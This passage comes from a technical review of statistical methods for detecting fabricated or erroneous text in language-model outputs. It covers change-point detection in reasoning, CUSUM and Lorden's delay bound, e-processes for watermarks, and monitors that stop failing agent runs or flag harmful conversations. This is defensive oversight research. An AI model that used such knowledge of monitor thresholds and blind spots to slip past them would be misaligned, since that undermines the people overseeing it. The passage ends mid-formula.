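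The larger problem is that accuracy drops on models and datasets not used in training. The usable detector located about 75% of first errors in outputs from the model it was trained on, but 27% to 35% in outputs from other models, where its AUROC fell to between 0.334 and 0.585. When Alvarez and Baheri left PRM800K out of the training data, accuracy on it fell from 92.9% to 9.7%. Setting a threshold on such scores would need new labelled data for each model and probably for each kind of problem.

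Their measurements also raise doubts about the lasting-change model. In the projection they use, 83.9% of first wrong steps lay outside the normal range of correct steps, but only 41.1% of later steps did. The scores partly recover even though the labels stay changed after the first wrong step. A method based on scores staying high would lose power, and one designed to detect a temporary rise might place the end of the error too early.

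Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, deal with this by giving each step two labels. The first records whether the step itself introduces an error, and the second records whether the reasoning up to that point is in a bad state, which can end if the model corrects itself. They had Claude 4.5 label more than 200,000 steps from three models. For the Llama model, 38.8% of steps introduced an error but 59.0% were in a bad state, so at least a third of the steps in a bad state introduced no error themselves. That share was at least half for the DeepSeek model.

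The detector first estimates the step label from the activations, then uses that estimate to help predict the state. Its AUROC for the state was 0.87 to 0.88 averaged over all steps. At the final step, which decides whether the whole solution is judged wrong, it was 0.73 for Llama, 0.81 for Qwen and 0.92 for DeepSeek. New errors also became harder to separate from sound steps as a solution went on. The AUROC of the step score fell from about 0.89 in the first third of a solution to 0.82 in the last.

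In the individual solutions Lu and colleagues examined, the state score rose quickly after an error and fell only after several correct steps. This could be a real feature of reasoning, but the training method encourages it. One part of the loss penalises the state score only when it is lower than the step score, so the detector learns to follow rises more closely than falls. Lu and colleagues also filtered out some solutions with implausibly sudden recoveries. Because the state score falls late, it is a poor guide to the step at which the model corrected itself.

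Some errors may have no clear starting point in a model's activations. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that activations at the first step predicted, with an AUROC of 0.787, whether a solution would fail, although the 95% interval ran from 0.634 to 0.840. In Qwen2.5-3B, the scores of failing and successful solutions were furthest apart at that first step. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew gradually from 0.11 to 0.38. A change-point method has no clean stretch to compare with in the 3B model and no sudden jump to find in the 7B model, even if an annotator can point to the step where the algebra goes wrong.

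## Raising an alarm while the text is still being written

The change-point methods described so far use text from both sides of a boundary. A monitor that runs while the model writes has only the tokens already produced, and it has to raise an alarm quickly, before a reader may see an error such as an invented citation. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that trustworthy deployment of language models requires sequential alarms linked to human review.

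### A running total that resets at zero

The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probability densities of a score on sound and on fabricated tokens. Each new score $x_t$ adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running total that can't fall below zero:

$$S_t=\max\!\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right),\qquad S_0=0 .$$

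The alarm sounds when the CUSUM $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. For the detector in the running example, the log-likelihood ratio is $1.8x_t-1.62$, so only scores above 0.9 raise $S_t$. In the 16-token sequence from the last section, tokens 7 to 10 have high scores. None of the first six tokens scores above 0.9, so $S_t$ is still zero when the high run begins.

| Token | Score | Log-likelihood ratio | CUSUM | Total without resets |
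|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.5 | −2.52 | 0 | −9.72 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.88 | 2.88 | −6.84 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 3.96 | 6.84 | −2.88 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 3.06 | 9.90 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.78 | 13.68 | 3.96 |
| 11 | −0.4 | −2.34 | 11.34 | 1.62 |

With a threshold of 4.6, the alarm sounds at token 8, the second token of the run. Without resets, the total would be −9.72 at the start of the run and peak at 3.96, below the threshold.

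*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM to find the step where a model's reasoning becomes confident. It points out that $S_t$ equals the largest total over all possible starting points. CUSUM therefore searches every window that ends at the newest token while storing only one number. The highest $S_t$ over a whole text is Karlin and Altschul's segment score, so the threshold of 10.6 calculated for that score again flags 1% of clean 2,000-token answers. A threshold of about 3 would give one false alarm per 100 clean tokens.

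### The shortest possible delay

Detection delay is the number of tokens between the start of a fabrication and the alarm. In 1971 Gary Lorden studied how short the average delay can be in the worst case over all positions of the change and all scores before it. According to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), much of Lorden's early work on such problems grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

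The answer depends on the average run length $\gamma$ and on how much evidence a bad token supplies on average. That evidence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D=\mathbb{E}_1\!\left[\ln\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_1$ is the average over fabricated tokens and the unit is the nat. Lorden's bound is approximately

$$\text{delay}\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}.$$

To limit false alarms to one per $\gamma$ tokens, a monitor must accumulate about $\ln\gamma$ nats of evidence before it raises an alarm. Each bad token supplies $D$ nats on average, so the detection delay is at least about $\ln\gamma/D$ tokens, a bound that CUSUM reaches as $\gamma$ grows. For normally distributed scores with unit variance, an upward shift of $\mu$ gives $D=\mu^2/2$, which is 1.62 nats for the example's shift of 1.8.

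| Clean tokens between false alarms | Bound for a shift of 1.8 | Bound for a shift of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 tokens | 11 tokens |
| 10,000 | 5.7 tokens | 23 tokens |
| 200,000 | 7.5 tokens | 30 tokens |

With the good detector, making false alarms 2,000 times rarer adds fewer than five tokens to the delay. But halving the shift quadruples the delay. The last row corresponds to flagging 1% of clean 2,000-token answers. At that false-alarm rate, the example's CUSUM usually crosses its threshold before the ten-token citation ends, but a detector with half the shift usually would not.

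*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) states the conditions for the classical bound, which include independent observations and a positive, finite divergence. The bound is a first-order approximation, so a monitor can do slightly better than the formula when $\gamma$ is small.

### Itkin's test on RAGTruth

Itkin applied this theory to the 2,700 answers in RAGTruth's test set. Every detector used the same 33 features per token, which came from text statistics, NLI and token probabilities, and used only tokens already written. Assuming the features were independent and normally distributed gave a divergence of about 3.5 nats per token. At one false alarm per 100 clean tokens, the bound on detection delay is $\ln 100/3.5\approx1.3$ tokens. A second estimate that didn't assume normality gave 2.8 nats, or 1.6 tokens.

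Two of the five detectors judged each token separately, one with logistic regression and the other with boosted trees, a non-linear classifier made of many small decision trees. A third was a recurrent network that read from left to right and raised an alarm when its output crossed a threshold. The "learned CUSUM" fed the same network's output into

$$S_t=\max\!\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{\hat p_t}{1-\hat p_t}-k\right),$$

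where $\hat p_t$ is the network's probability that token $t$ is fabricated, and $k$ lies halfway between the average log-odds of sound and fabricated tokens. The fifth detector was a CUSUM that fitted a bell curve to each feature. Itkin adjusted the thresholds so that the detectors had equal average run lengths. The table gives the mean delay on the onsets that each detector caught, with the share caught in brackets.

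| Detector | One false alarm per 50 tokens | Per 100 tokens | Per 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
| Boosted trees | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 11.2 (26%) | 13.4 (30%) | 14.0 (27%) |
| Learned CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |
| Lorden's bound | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The bell-curve CUSUM took about 41 tokens to raise an alarm because its assumed densities fit the features badly. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the learned CUSUM was the fastest at 11.5 tokens, but that delay is about nine times the bound, and the method caught only 24% of onsets. The delay is also slightly longer than the average fabricated span, so many of the alarms must have come after the span had ended.

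Itkin also reports a delay that includes misses, counting each one as the number of tokens left in the answer. By this measure, the delays were 56 to 66 tokens, in answers that average about 120. The gap between detectors is much smaller, which suggests that part of the learned CUSUM's speed comes from averaging over fewer, easier onsets.

The share of onsets caught is less informative than it seems, because Itkin counts an onset as caught if the first alarm comes at or after it, however late, and as missed if the first alarm comes earlier. Suppose a 120-token answer goes wrong at token 40. A monitor that ignored the text and raised alarms at random, once per 100 tokens on average, would catch the onset 38% of the time, with an average delay of 35 tokens, or 63 counting misses. Real onsets vary in position, so this is only a rough comparison, but logistic regression seems to have done little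 better than random alarms. The learned CUSUM's delay of 11.5 tokens is clearly better than chance, but its 24% catch rate is not. It probably caught more onsets with stricter thresholds because it then raised fewer alarms before the onset, which count as misses.

Itkin describes this as detection with few false alarms, but one per 100 tokens would interrupt most clean answers of this length.

### Better scores helped more than accumulation

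The learned CUSUM raised the alarm 19.3 tokens sooner than logistic regression. Itkin attributes 12.9 of those tokens (95% interval 8.8 to 17.0) to the boosted trees' better per-token score. Adding CUSUM to the trees saved another 4.5 (1.8 to 7.1), and replacing the trees with the recurrent network saved a further 1.9, which is within the noise. When Itkin retrained everything from five random starting points, accumulating scores still saved 3.4 tokens on average.

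Rescaling the scores can't close the remaining gap. Suppose a CUSUM adds an increment $Y$ at each token that is negative on average for sound tokens and positive for fabricated ones. Let $\omega$ be the positive solution of $\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\omega Y}]=1$, where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average over sound tokens (it plays the role of Karlin and Altschul's $\lambda$). For a high threshold $h$ and independent increments, the average run length is about $e^{\omega h}$ and the delay is about $h/\mathbb{E}_1[Y]$. Combining these gives

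$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{\omega\,\mathbb{E}_1[Y]} .$$

Doubling every increment doubles $\mathbb{E}_1[Y]$ but halves $\omega$, so the delay stays the same. For the learned CUSUM, $\omega$ was 0.95 and $\mathbb{E}_1[Y]$ was 0.82, so their product is 0.78 nats per token instead of 3.5. The formula then predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half the delay Itkin measured.

The best increasing transformation of the scores raised the information only from 0.78 to 0.87 nats. Itkin also tried a training penalty on the variance of clean scores, which shrank the gap between sound and fabricated tokens by the same proportion and left the delay unchanged. Features that measured how far five resampled answers contradicted each sentence added new information but didn't make the trained detector faster.

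One reason is that the 3.5 nats mostly reflect differences in how widely the features vary. The shift in their means accounts for only 0.40 nats, and a CUSUM on a single score mainly detects shifts in the mean. A detector that instead used the change in variation and correlation caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the boosted trees, though only for answers from open-weight models.

The 1.3-token lower bound on the delay is also uncertain, because it assumes that a token's features are independent of its neighbours' once we know whether each token is sound. Several features are averages or totals over earlier tokens, so each token adds less information than the formula assumes, and the true minimum delay is probably longer. Correcting the formula for autocorrelation gives 126 tokens, far above the measured 11.5. This correction only holds over stretches much longer than the 22-token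 correlation time, and the alarm comes well within that time. Neither formula describes this detector well. The study also uses a single collection of answers and considers only the first onset in each, so it doesn't test how a monitor should restart after an alarm.

Activations might provide a stronger signal than these features. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports that a monitor based on activations crossed its threshold an average of 1.2 tokens after a factual error began, with 68.4% recall and 71.8% precision on the tokens of fabricated entities. It gives no average run length, so these figures aren't comparable with Itkin's. It also notes that using the monitor to stop a model would require tracking false interruptions.

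### Changes that end before the alarm

Lorden's theory assumes that the change lasts until someone detects it. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) explains that average delay is much less meaningful when the change is temporary, because a monitor can miss the change entirely. A better target is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm within a fixed number of tokens after the change begins, at a given average run length.

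*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) proves that the best rule for this target uses only as many of the most recent observations as the time limit allows. If the alarm has to come at the first bad token, the rule is a threshold on the newest score. With a ten-token limit, it combines the evidence from the last ten tokens, which is close to the rolling-window rules that worked well on long prompts. CUSUM remains usable for temporary changes. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) derives thresholds that limit the probability of any false alarm, whether the change to be detected is lasting or temporary.

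Online detection may be easier when the unit is larger and the change persists. *DialFork* (2026) tests whether detectors can identify when a conversational agent departs from the procedure it should follow. Simple detectors trained on correct dialogues flagged 93–95% of departures, with false alarms on 12–16% of correct dialogues. They placed the departures within about two turns, which can still be a long delay when a conversation is going wrong.

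### Evidence that anyone can check at any time

A CUSUM threshold controls how often false alarms occur, but not the probability that an error-free answer will trigger one at some point. Repeating an ordinary test after every token doesn't limit that probability either, because each repetition is another chance to cross the threshold. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports this problem in streams of language-model evaluations. Among streams where nothing had changed, an uncorrected rolling test raised false alarms on 75% in one dataset and 67% in another.

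An e-process avoids this problem. It is a non-negative measure of evidence $M_t$ that starts at 1 and, on clean text, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever someone decides to stop. Ville's inequality then says that

$$\Pr\!\left(M_t\ge\frac1\alpha\text{ at any time}\right)\le\alpha .$$

A gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars, however long the game lasts. In this analogy, fabrication would show up as an unusual winning streak.

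Watermarks make the bets easy to define. For the scheme that Blanchet and colleagues analyse, Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*, take each token's pseudorandom number $Y$, set $Z=-\ln(1-Y)$ and use

$$M_t=(1-b)^t\,e^{\,b(Z_1+\dots+Z_t)},$$

where $b$, between 0 and 1, controls how aggressively the process bets. With $b=\tfrac12$, each token multiplies the evidence by $0.5/\sqrt{1-Y}$, which averages exactly 1 over unmarked text. A number above 0.75 raises the evidence and a lower one reduces it.

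| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y$ | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Factor | 2.5 | 0.71 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Evidence $M_t$ | 2.5 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 14 | 70 | 175 |

With $\alpha=0.01$, the alarm comes at the seventh token, when the evidence passes 100. The 1% limit on the probability of a false alarm would be the same if the text ran to a million tokens.

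Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, compared e-processes with standard tests on simulated texts and on text from the model OPT-1.3B. When they checked the standard tests after every token, the false-positive rate per text climbed quickly, while the rate for e-processes stayed within its limit. Averaging two e-processes gave roughly the same power as the standard tests at a fixed length.

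Those results are for text that carries the watermark from the beginning. In one experiment, between 10% and 50% of the tokens were replaced with unmarked ones, but only after the first 50 tokens. A fabrication in the middle of an answer is a less favourable case, because the text to be detected comes after the normal text instead of before it.

### What a long clean opening costs

On unmarked text, the process with $b=\tfrac12$ loses an average of 0.19 nats per token, so after 100 tokens its evidence has typically fallen to about four billionths. If marked text then begins, with four equally likely candidates at every position, each token adds about 0.35 nats. The process then needs about 69 marked tokens to raise an alarm at $\alpha=0.01$, compared with 13 if the marked text had come first.

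The invented citation is a much worse case. A plain e-process multiplies the example's likelihood ratios, so it equals the exponential of the running total without resets. The 1,203 sound tokens before the citation lower that total by about 1,950 on average, and the citation adds back 16. Su and colleagues reduce such losses by using the earlier tokens to set the size of each bet. But after a long opening without errors, the bets would be very small, so the process would probably also react slowly when the text changes.

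Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo solve this by restarting. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, begin a new e-process at every token and add up the evidence from all of them. As *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) explains, Lorden had proposed a similar scheme, which starts a new test at every observation and stops when any of them rejects. If $L_t$ is the factor for token $t$, the sum and the corresponding maximum are easy to update:

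$$M_t^{\text{sum}}=L_t\,(M_{t-1}^{\text{sum}}+1),\qquad M_t^{\text{max}}=L_t\,\max(M_{t-1}^{\text{max}},1).$$

With exact likelihood ratios, the version that uses the maximum is CUSUM on an exponential scale. In the 16-token sequence, the sum is 0.16 after token 6, 21 after token 7 and 1,134 after token 8. It therefore passes 100 at token 8, the same token where CUSUM raised its alarm. The plain e-process stays below 100 throughout, with a peak of 52.

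Restarting limits how often false alarms occur, as CUSUM does, but not the probability that one ever occurs. On clean text, each e-process has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected sum when the alarm sounds can't exceed the expected number of tokens written by then. If the alarm sounds when the sum reaches $1/\alpha$, a false alarm therefore takes at least $1/\alpha$ tokens on average.

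If an answer is at most $n$ tokens long, the same argument limits the chance of a false alarm to $n\alpha$. To keep that chance to at most 1% for 2,000-token answers, the sum has to reach 200,000 before the alarm is raised. At 1.62 nats per bad token, the sum reaches that threshold after about 7.5 bad tokens, which is still within the citation.

For answers of unlimited length, Shin and colleagues give each restart a starting weight, and the weights sum to at most 1. This again limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but the delay now grows with the logarithm of the change's position. If the restart at token $j$ has weight $1/(j(j+1))$, detecting the citation at $\alpha=0.01$ takes about 11.6 tokens, slightly more than the citation contains.

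*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a method that decides when a model has written enough to stop, and restarts when the text's statistics drift. This method also requires more evidence after each restart. At a total error limit of 10%, the required evidence rises from 16.4 in the first segment to 411 in the fifth. The guarantee covers only whether the model has produced enough information, and even with an additional check, 10.9% of the answers the method stopped were wrong.

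### When the likelihood ratio is only an estimate

E-detectors don't require independent scores, but each factor must average at most 1 on clean text given everything that came before. Autocorrelation easily breaks this rule. Suppose neighbouring clean scores have a correlation of 0.94 and the current score is 2. The next score then averages 1.88, and a likelihood ratio that assumes independence averages about 7, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. A valid factor would need the distribution of each clean score given the earlier ones, which nobody knows for a fabrication detector.

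Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, estimate the ratio and then calibrate the threshold. Their method monitors agents, language models that carry out a task in several steps. A verifier, usually another model, scores each step, and the goal is to stop runs that will end in failure. The evidence after step $t$ compares the whole sequence of scores so far:

$$M_t=\frac{p(s_1,\dots,s_t\mid\text{failure})}{p(s_1,\dots,s_t\mid\text{success})} .$$

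This allows the scores to depend on each other. It should also reduce the loss from a clean opening, because runs that eventually fail often begin well too. A separate classifier for each step estimates the ratio.

The exact ratio would be an e-process, with a threshold of $1/\alpha$. Because the estimated ratio can be wrong, Sadhuka and colleagues instead calibrate the threshold on held-out successful runs, much as one calibrates a scan on clean outputs. With a stated confidence, at most the permitted share of successful runs will cross the threshold. Their settings require at least 49 successful runs for a 10% limit and about 765 for a 1% limit.

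On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they compared the methods at a limit of 40% false alarms per run:

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Calibrated threshold on the verifier's score | 12% | 36% |
| Uncalibrated verifier score | 60% | 84% |

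The second method slightly exceeded the limit, which is expected if the estimated ratio isn't an exact e-process. On mathematics problems with a 30% limit, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. These limits would be far too loose for a service that interrupts people, but they can make sense for an agent that just tries again.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found much less benefit from accumulating evidence. Their method raised an alarm as soon as the newest verifier score crossed a single calibrated threshold. They compared it with the calibrated and Ville-based versions of E-valuator on mathematics solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B. The simple threshold had about the same power as calibrated E-valuator when both gave the same kind of guarantee. It flagged wrong solutions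 about halfway through, while both versions of E-valuator took much longer. The Ville-based version exceeded its limit on Mistral at targets of 5% and 10%.

On harmful conversations, calibrated E-valuator had the highest power with Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, but the simple thresholds did best with a verifier trained to judge harm token by token. A verifier that reads everything written so far already combines much of the evidence, so adding up its scores may gain little, much as accumulation did in Itkin's study. This could explain why Sadhuka and colleagues saw a large benefit on HotpotQA, where the verifier was a general model asked to state a probability in words.

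The choice of score mattered more. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with the lowest token probability in each step, power fell from above 90% to around 50%, with the false alarm rate per solution limited to about 30%. Power dropped substantially for all four monitors they tested, including both versions of E-valuator.

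## Controlling errors when many tokens and passages are tested

When the full scan flags the example answer, it shows only that something in the answer is probably wrong, not that every token in the winning window is invented. The citation's ten scores add up to 18 on average, so a window with the citation and three sound tokens has a standardized total of $18/\sqrt{13}\approx5.0$, still above the threshold of 4.9. Deciding which tokens to distrust takes further tests, and each test adds another chance of error.

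### What a significant window shows

Neuroscientists face the same problem because one of their standard tests, the cluster-based permutation test, works much like a scan. It compares two experimental conditions at every time point of a brain recording, joins neighbouring points that pass a threshold, and adds up their values. It then compares each total with the largest totals obtained after shuffling the condition labels. Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019), in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance of effect*, warn that a significant result does not support statements about when an effect starts or stops. *How NOT to interpret results from a cluster-based permutation test*, guidance for users of the FieldTrip software toolbox, explains that a cluster's extent depends partly on the threshold for joining points. More data can also make an effect detectable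 earlier, although the effect itself starts no earlier.

Sassenhagen and Draschkow added a known signal to 50 of 100 noise trials and repeated the test 10,000 times. The first significant point came before the signal's true start in more than 20% of runs, and it was off by at least 40 ms in more than 10%. *Using cluster-based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* (Rousselet, 2024) compared six methods in a similar simulation with synthetic noise. The table gives the results for a signal that starts at 160 ms.

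| Method | Typical delay of the estimated start | Mean absolute error | Runs with the start too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster test | 34 ms | 34 ms | 0.3% |
| Cluster-depth test | 40 ms | 42 ms | 3% |
| Threshold for the maximum over all time points | 44 ms | 46 ms | 1.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 22 ms | 49 ms | 32% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 40 ms | 43 ms | 5.4% |
| Binary segmentation | 24 ms | 25 ms | 5.6% |

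The cluster test gives no guarantee about individual time points, yet it located the start of the signal better than the four methods that give each point its own p-value. Binary segmentation did best, but Rousselet set it to look for exactly two changes. All the estimates tended to be late, partly because the signal rose gradually from zero. The delay should be shorter for a fabrication score that jumps at the first false token.

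The cluster-depth test is meant to reduce false claims about single points. It compares each point in a cluster only with points at the same position in clusters from shuffled data, so a third point is compared only with other third points. *The Cluster Depth Tests* (2021) proves that this limits false claims in large samples when a cluster contains at most one block of real effect. The guarantee can fail when a short gap separates two real effects, as when a correct "and" joins two invented names. According to the paper, such errors should be rare because the points in the gap must also pass the threshold by chance, but they often would if the fabrication scores were strongly autocorrelated.

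If a scan's threshold accounts for the maximum over all windows, we can say with 99% confidence that every window above the 1% threshold contains at least one bad token. This claim about location assumes that correct tokens in a faulty answer score as they would in an error-free one. Detecting that an answer contains an error somewhere doesn't require this assumption. A detector that carries information between tokens, such as Itkin's recurrent network, probably violates the assumption by raising the scores of correct tokens next to a fabrication.

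### Ten p-values and three corrections

Suppose someone divides an answer into ten passages before seeing any scores and calculates a p-value for each. The Bonferroni correction flags the passages whose p-values are at most $\alpha/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests. This keeps the probability of making any false discovery, called the family-wise error rate, at or below $\alpha$.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among everything flagged. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ with

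$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{\alpha k}{m},$$

and flags the $k$ smallest. Benjamini–Yekutieli does the same after dividing each limit by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, which is 2.93 for ten tests. The table shows the limits for $\alpha=0.05$.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0041 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
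| 3 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

Bonferroni flags two passages, Benjamini–Hochberg six and Benjamini–Yekutieli one. The fifth p-value exceeds its Benjamini–Hochberg limit, but the procedure still flags that passage because the sixth p-value is within its limit.

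Bonferroni works under any dependence between the p-values, but Benjamini–Hochberg needs independence or a suitable form of positive dependence. Positively correlated, normally distributed scores qualify, so autocorrelation alone doesn't necessarily invalidate the procedure if each p-value is accurate. However, the guarantee applies only on average, so under strong dependence a procedure may make no false discoveries in most answers and flag an entire correct sentence in a few.

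The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between tests, but it divides the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds by a factor that grows with the number of tests. With 2,000 tokens the factor is about 8.2, so the procedure is stricter than Bonferroni unless it flags at least nine tokens. Bonferroni also controls the false discovery rate under any dependence, so Benjamini–Yekutieli is of little use for locating short fabrications.

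If an answer is clean, every flag is a false discovery, so limiting the false discovery rate to 5% also limits the share of clean answers flagged to 5%. In a faulty answer, the protection against any false flag is weaker, because each real discovery raises the threshold for the remaining p-values. Rousselet simulated 15 comparisons with no effect and five with a real effect. As the five real effects grew, Benjamini–Hochberg became more likely to flag at least one of the other 15, and the probability rose well above the nominal 5%. Similarly, a long fabricated passage can make false flags elsewhere in a text more likely. If the procedure correctly flags 90 tokens at a 10% rate, it can also flag about ten sound tokens, which could be a correct citation.

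Testing tokens one at a time also often misses a short fabrication. At a false discovery rate of 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg would flag at least one of the invented citation's tokens in fewer than a fifth of cases. The full scan added up the evidence from neighbouring tokens, so it detected the citation 79% of the time, even with a stricter limit on false alarms.

### Tokens, spans and claims

A false discovery rate is meaningful only if the unit of discovery is clear. Suppose a detector correctly flags a 40-token passage containing four false claims. It also flags four harmless runs of three tokens each, two of them in the same sound claim.

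| Unit | True discoveries | False discoveries | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40 | 12 | 23% |
| Claims | 4 | 3 | 43% |
| Spans | 1 | 4 | 80% |

A reviewer who checks the five highlighted spans one at a time will find that four are false alarms, even though more than three-quarters of the highlighted text is bad.

Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller proposed in 2007 that researchers with spatial data test clusters instead of single locations. A cluster counts as a true discovery if it contains signal anywhere. Testing clusters combines the evidence within each one and reduces the number of tests. A second round then tests locations inside the discovered clusters to remove those without signal. In the running example, the first round might test 200 fixed blocks of ten tokens. The citation falls across two blocks, with seven tokens in one of them, and Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% would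 detect that block about three-quarters of the time. Sentences or claims could also serve as blocks, provided their boundaries are chosen without using the scores.

For scans, David Siegmund, Nancy Zhang and Benjamin Yakir suggested in 2011 that neighbouring rejections count as a single discovery. Otherwise, one chance peak would produce dozens of overlapping false windows. Suppose the number of false groups follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$ and is independent of the number of true ones. If $R$ is the total number of groups found, the false discovery rate is then the average of

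$$\frac{\lambda}{R+1}.$$

The mean number of separate groups per clean output that exceed the threshold gives a direct estimate of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the scan finds three groups in an answer, the estimated false discovery rate is 5%. The same threshold would flag 18% of clean answers, so it suits a long report with several errors better than a system that screens mostly clean text.

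Controlling the rate within each answer does not control it across a whole stream of answers. Suppose 3,500 of 10,000 answers contain a fabrication, about the same share as in RAGTruth, and Benjamini–Hochberg runs separately on each answer at 10%. It may flag up to 650 of the 6,500 clean answers. If it also flags 700 (20%) of the faulty ones, nearly half of the flagged answers could be clean. Controlling the share of false flags in a reviewer's queue requires a procedure that covers all the answers together.

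### Finding a passage and testing it with the same scores

A passage picked for its high scores will look suspicious in any test that uses those scores again. If a monitor stops at the first token with a p-value below 0.01, that token will always seem significant at the 1% level, even in clean text.

Wei, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FissionGuard*, avoid this problem in watermarked text by splitting each token's evidence in two. Let $Z$ be a token's score, with a standard bell curve on unmarked text, and let $V$ be random noise with the same distribution. In the even split, the two parts are

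$$\frac{Z+V}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{Z-V}{\sqrt2}.$$

On unmarked text the two parts are independent, so the first can locate a passage without biasing a test that uses the second. A token with $Z=2.4$ and $V=0.6$ gives 2.1 for locating and 1.3 for testing. The signal is weaker in each part, so the expected standardized total for the invented citation would fall from 5.7 to 4.0.

The test also requires evidence that more than 25% of a passage is marked. It removes the strongest quarter of the second-part scores (32 in a 128-token passage) and tests the rest, to prevent a few very strong tokens from making the whole passage significant. An online procedure then uses the results of earlier tests to set the significance level for each new passage, to keep the false discovery rate among reported passages below its limit.

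Wei and colleagues tested FissionGuard on 4,096-token texts from two models, with four arrangements of marked tokens. The target false discovery rate was 10%, and the measured rates were below 1%. FissionGuard confirmed 89% to 97% of the candidate passages in which more than 25% of tokens were marked. Using odd-numbered tokens to locate passages and even-numbered ones to test them confirmed 74% to 94%. When they reported every candidate without a second test, 18% to 37% of reports were false.

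Autocorrelation in fabrication scores would break the separation between the search and the test. If neighbouring clean scores are correlated, the first part of one token's score remains correlated with the second part of its neighbour's, so a chance peak would appear in both. Noise with the same autocorrelation would restore the separation for normally distributed scores, but this requires an accurate estimate of the autocorrelation from clean outputs.

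Blanchet and colleagues control false discoveries among individual tokens with SPOT, which estimates the false share above a threshold by dividing the expected number of unmarked tokens there by the total observed. It then picks the lowest threshold with an acceptable estimate. In the running example, a threshold of 2.33 would give an estimate of roughly 20/23, or 87%. Raising the threshold to 3.5 lowers the false share only to about half, and on average less than one token of either kind remains above it. SPOT suits marks that random edits have scattered through a text. It does not account for fabricated tokens coming in runs, and its guarantee applies only as the text grows long.

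### Minimum counts for any passage a reader picks

Closed testing can give a valid minimum number of bad tokens for every passage a reader might choose, even if they look at the highlighted text first, change their mind or combine separate paragraphs. It does this by testing, for every possible set of tokens, the hypothesis that the set contains no bad tokens.

For example, tokens A, B and C might have independent scores of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3. The test rejects a set if its standardized total exceeds 1.645, which happens for 5% of sets without bad tokens.

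| Set | Standardized total | Could all its tokens be sound? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 | Yes |
| B | 1.40 | Yes |
| C | 1.30 | Yes |
| A and B | 2.05 | No |
| A and C | 1.98 | No |
| B and C | 1.91 | No |
| A, B and C | 2.42 | No |

Every pair of the three tokens contains at least one bad token, so at least two of the three must be bad. There is not enough evidence to identify any particular token as bad.

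In general, the minimum number of bad tokens in a selected set $R$ is

$$d(R)=\min_{I\text{ not rejected}}|R\setminus I| ,$$

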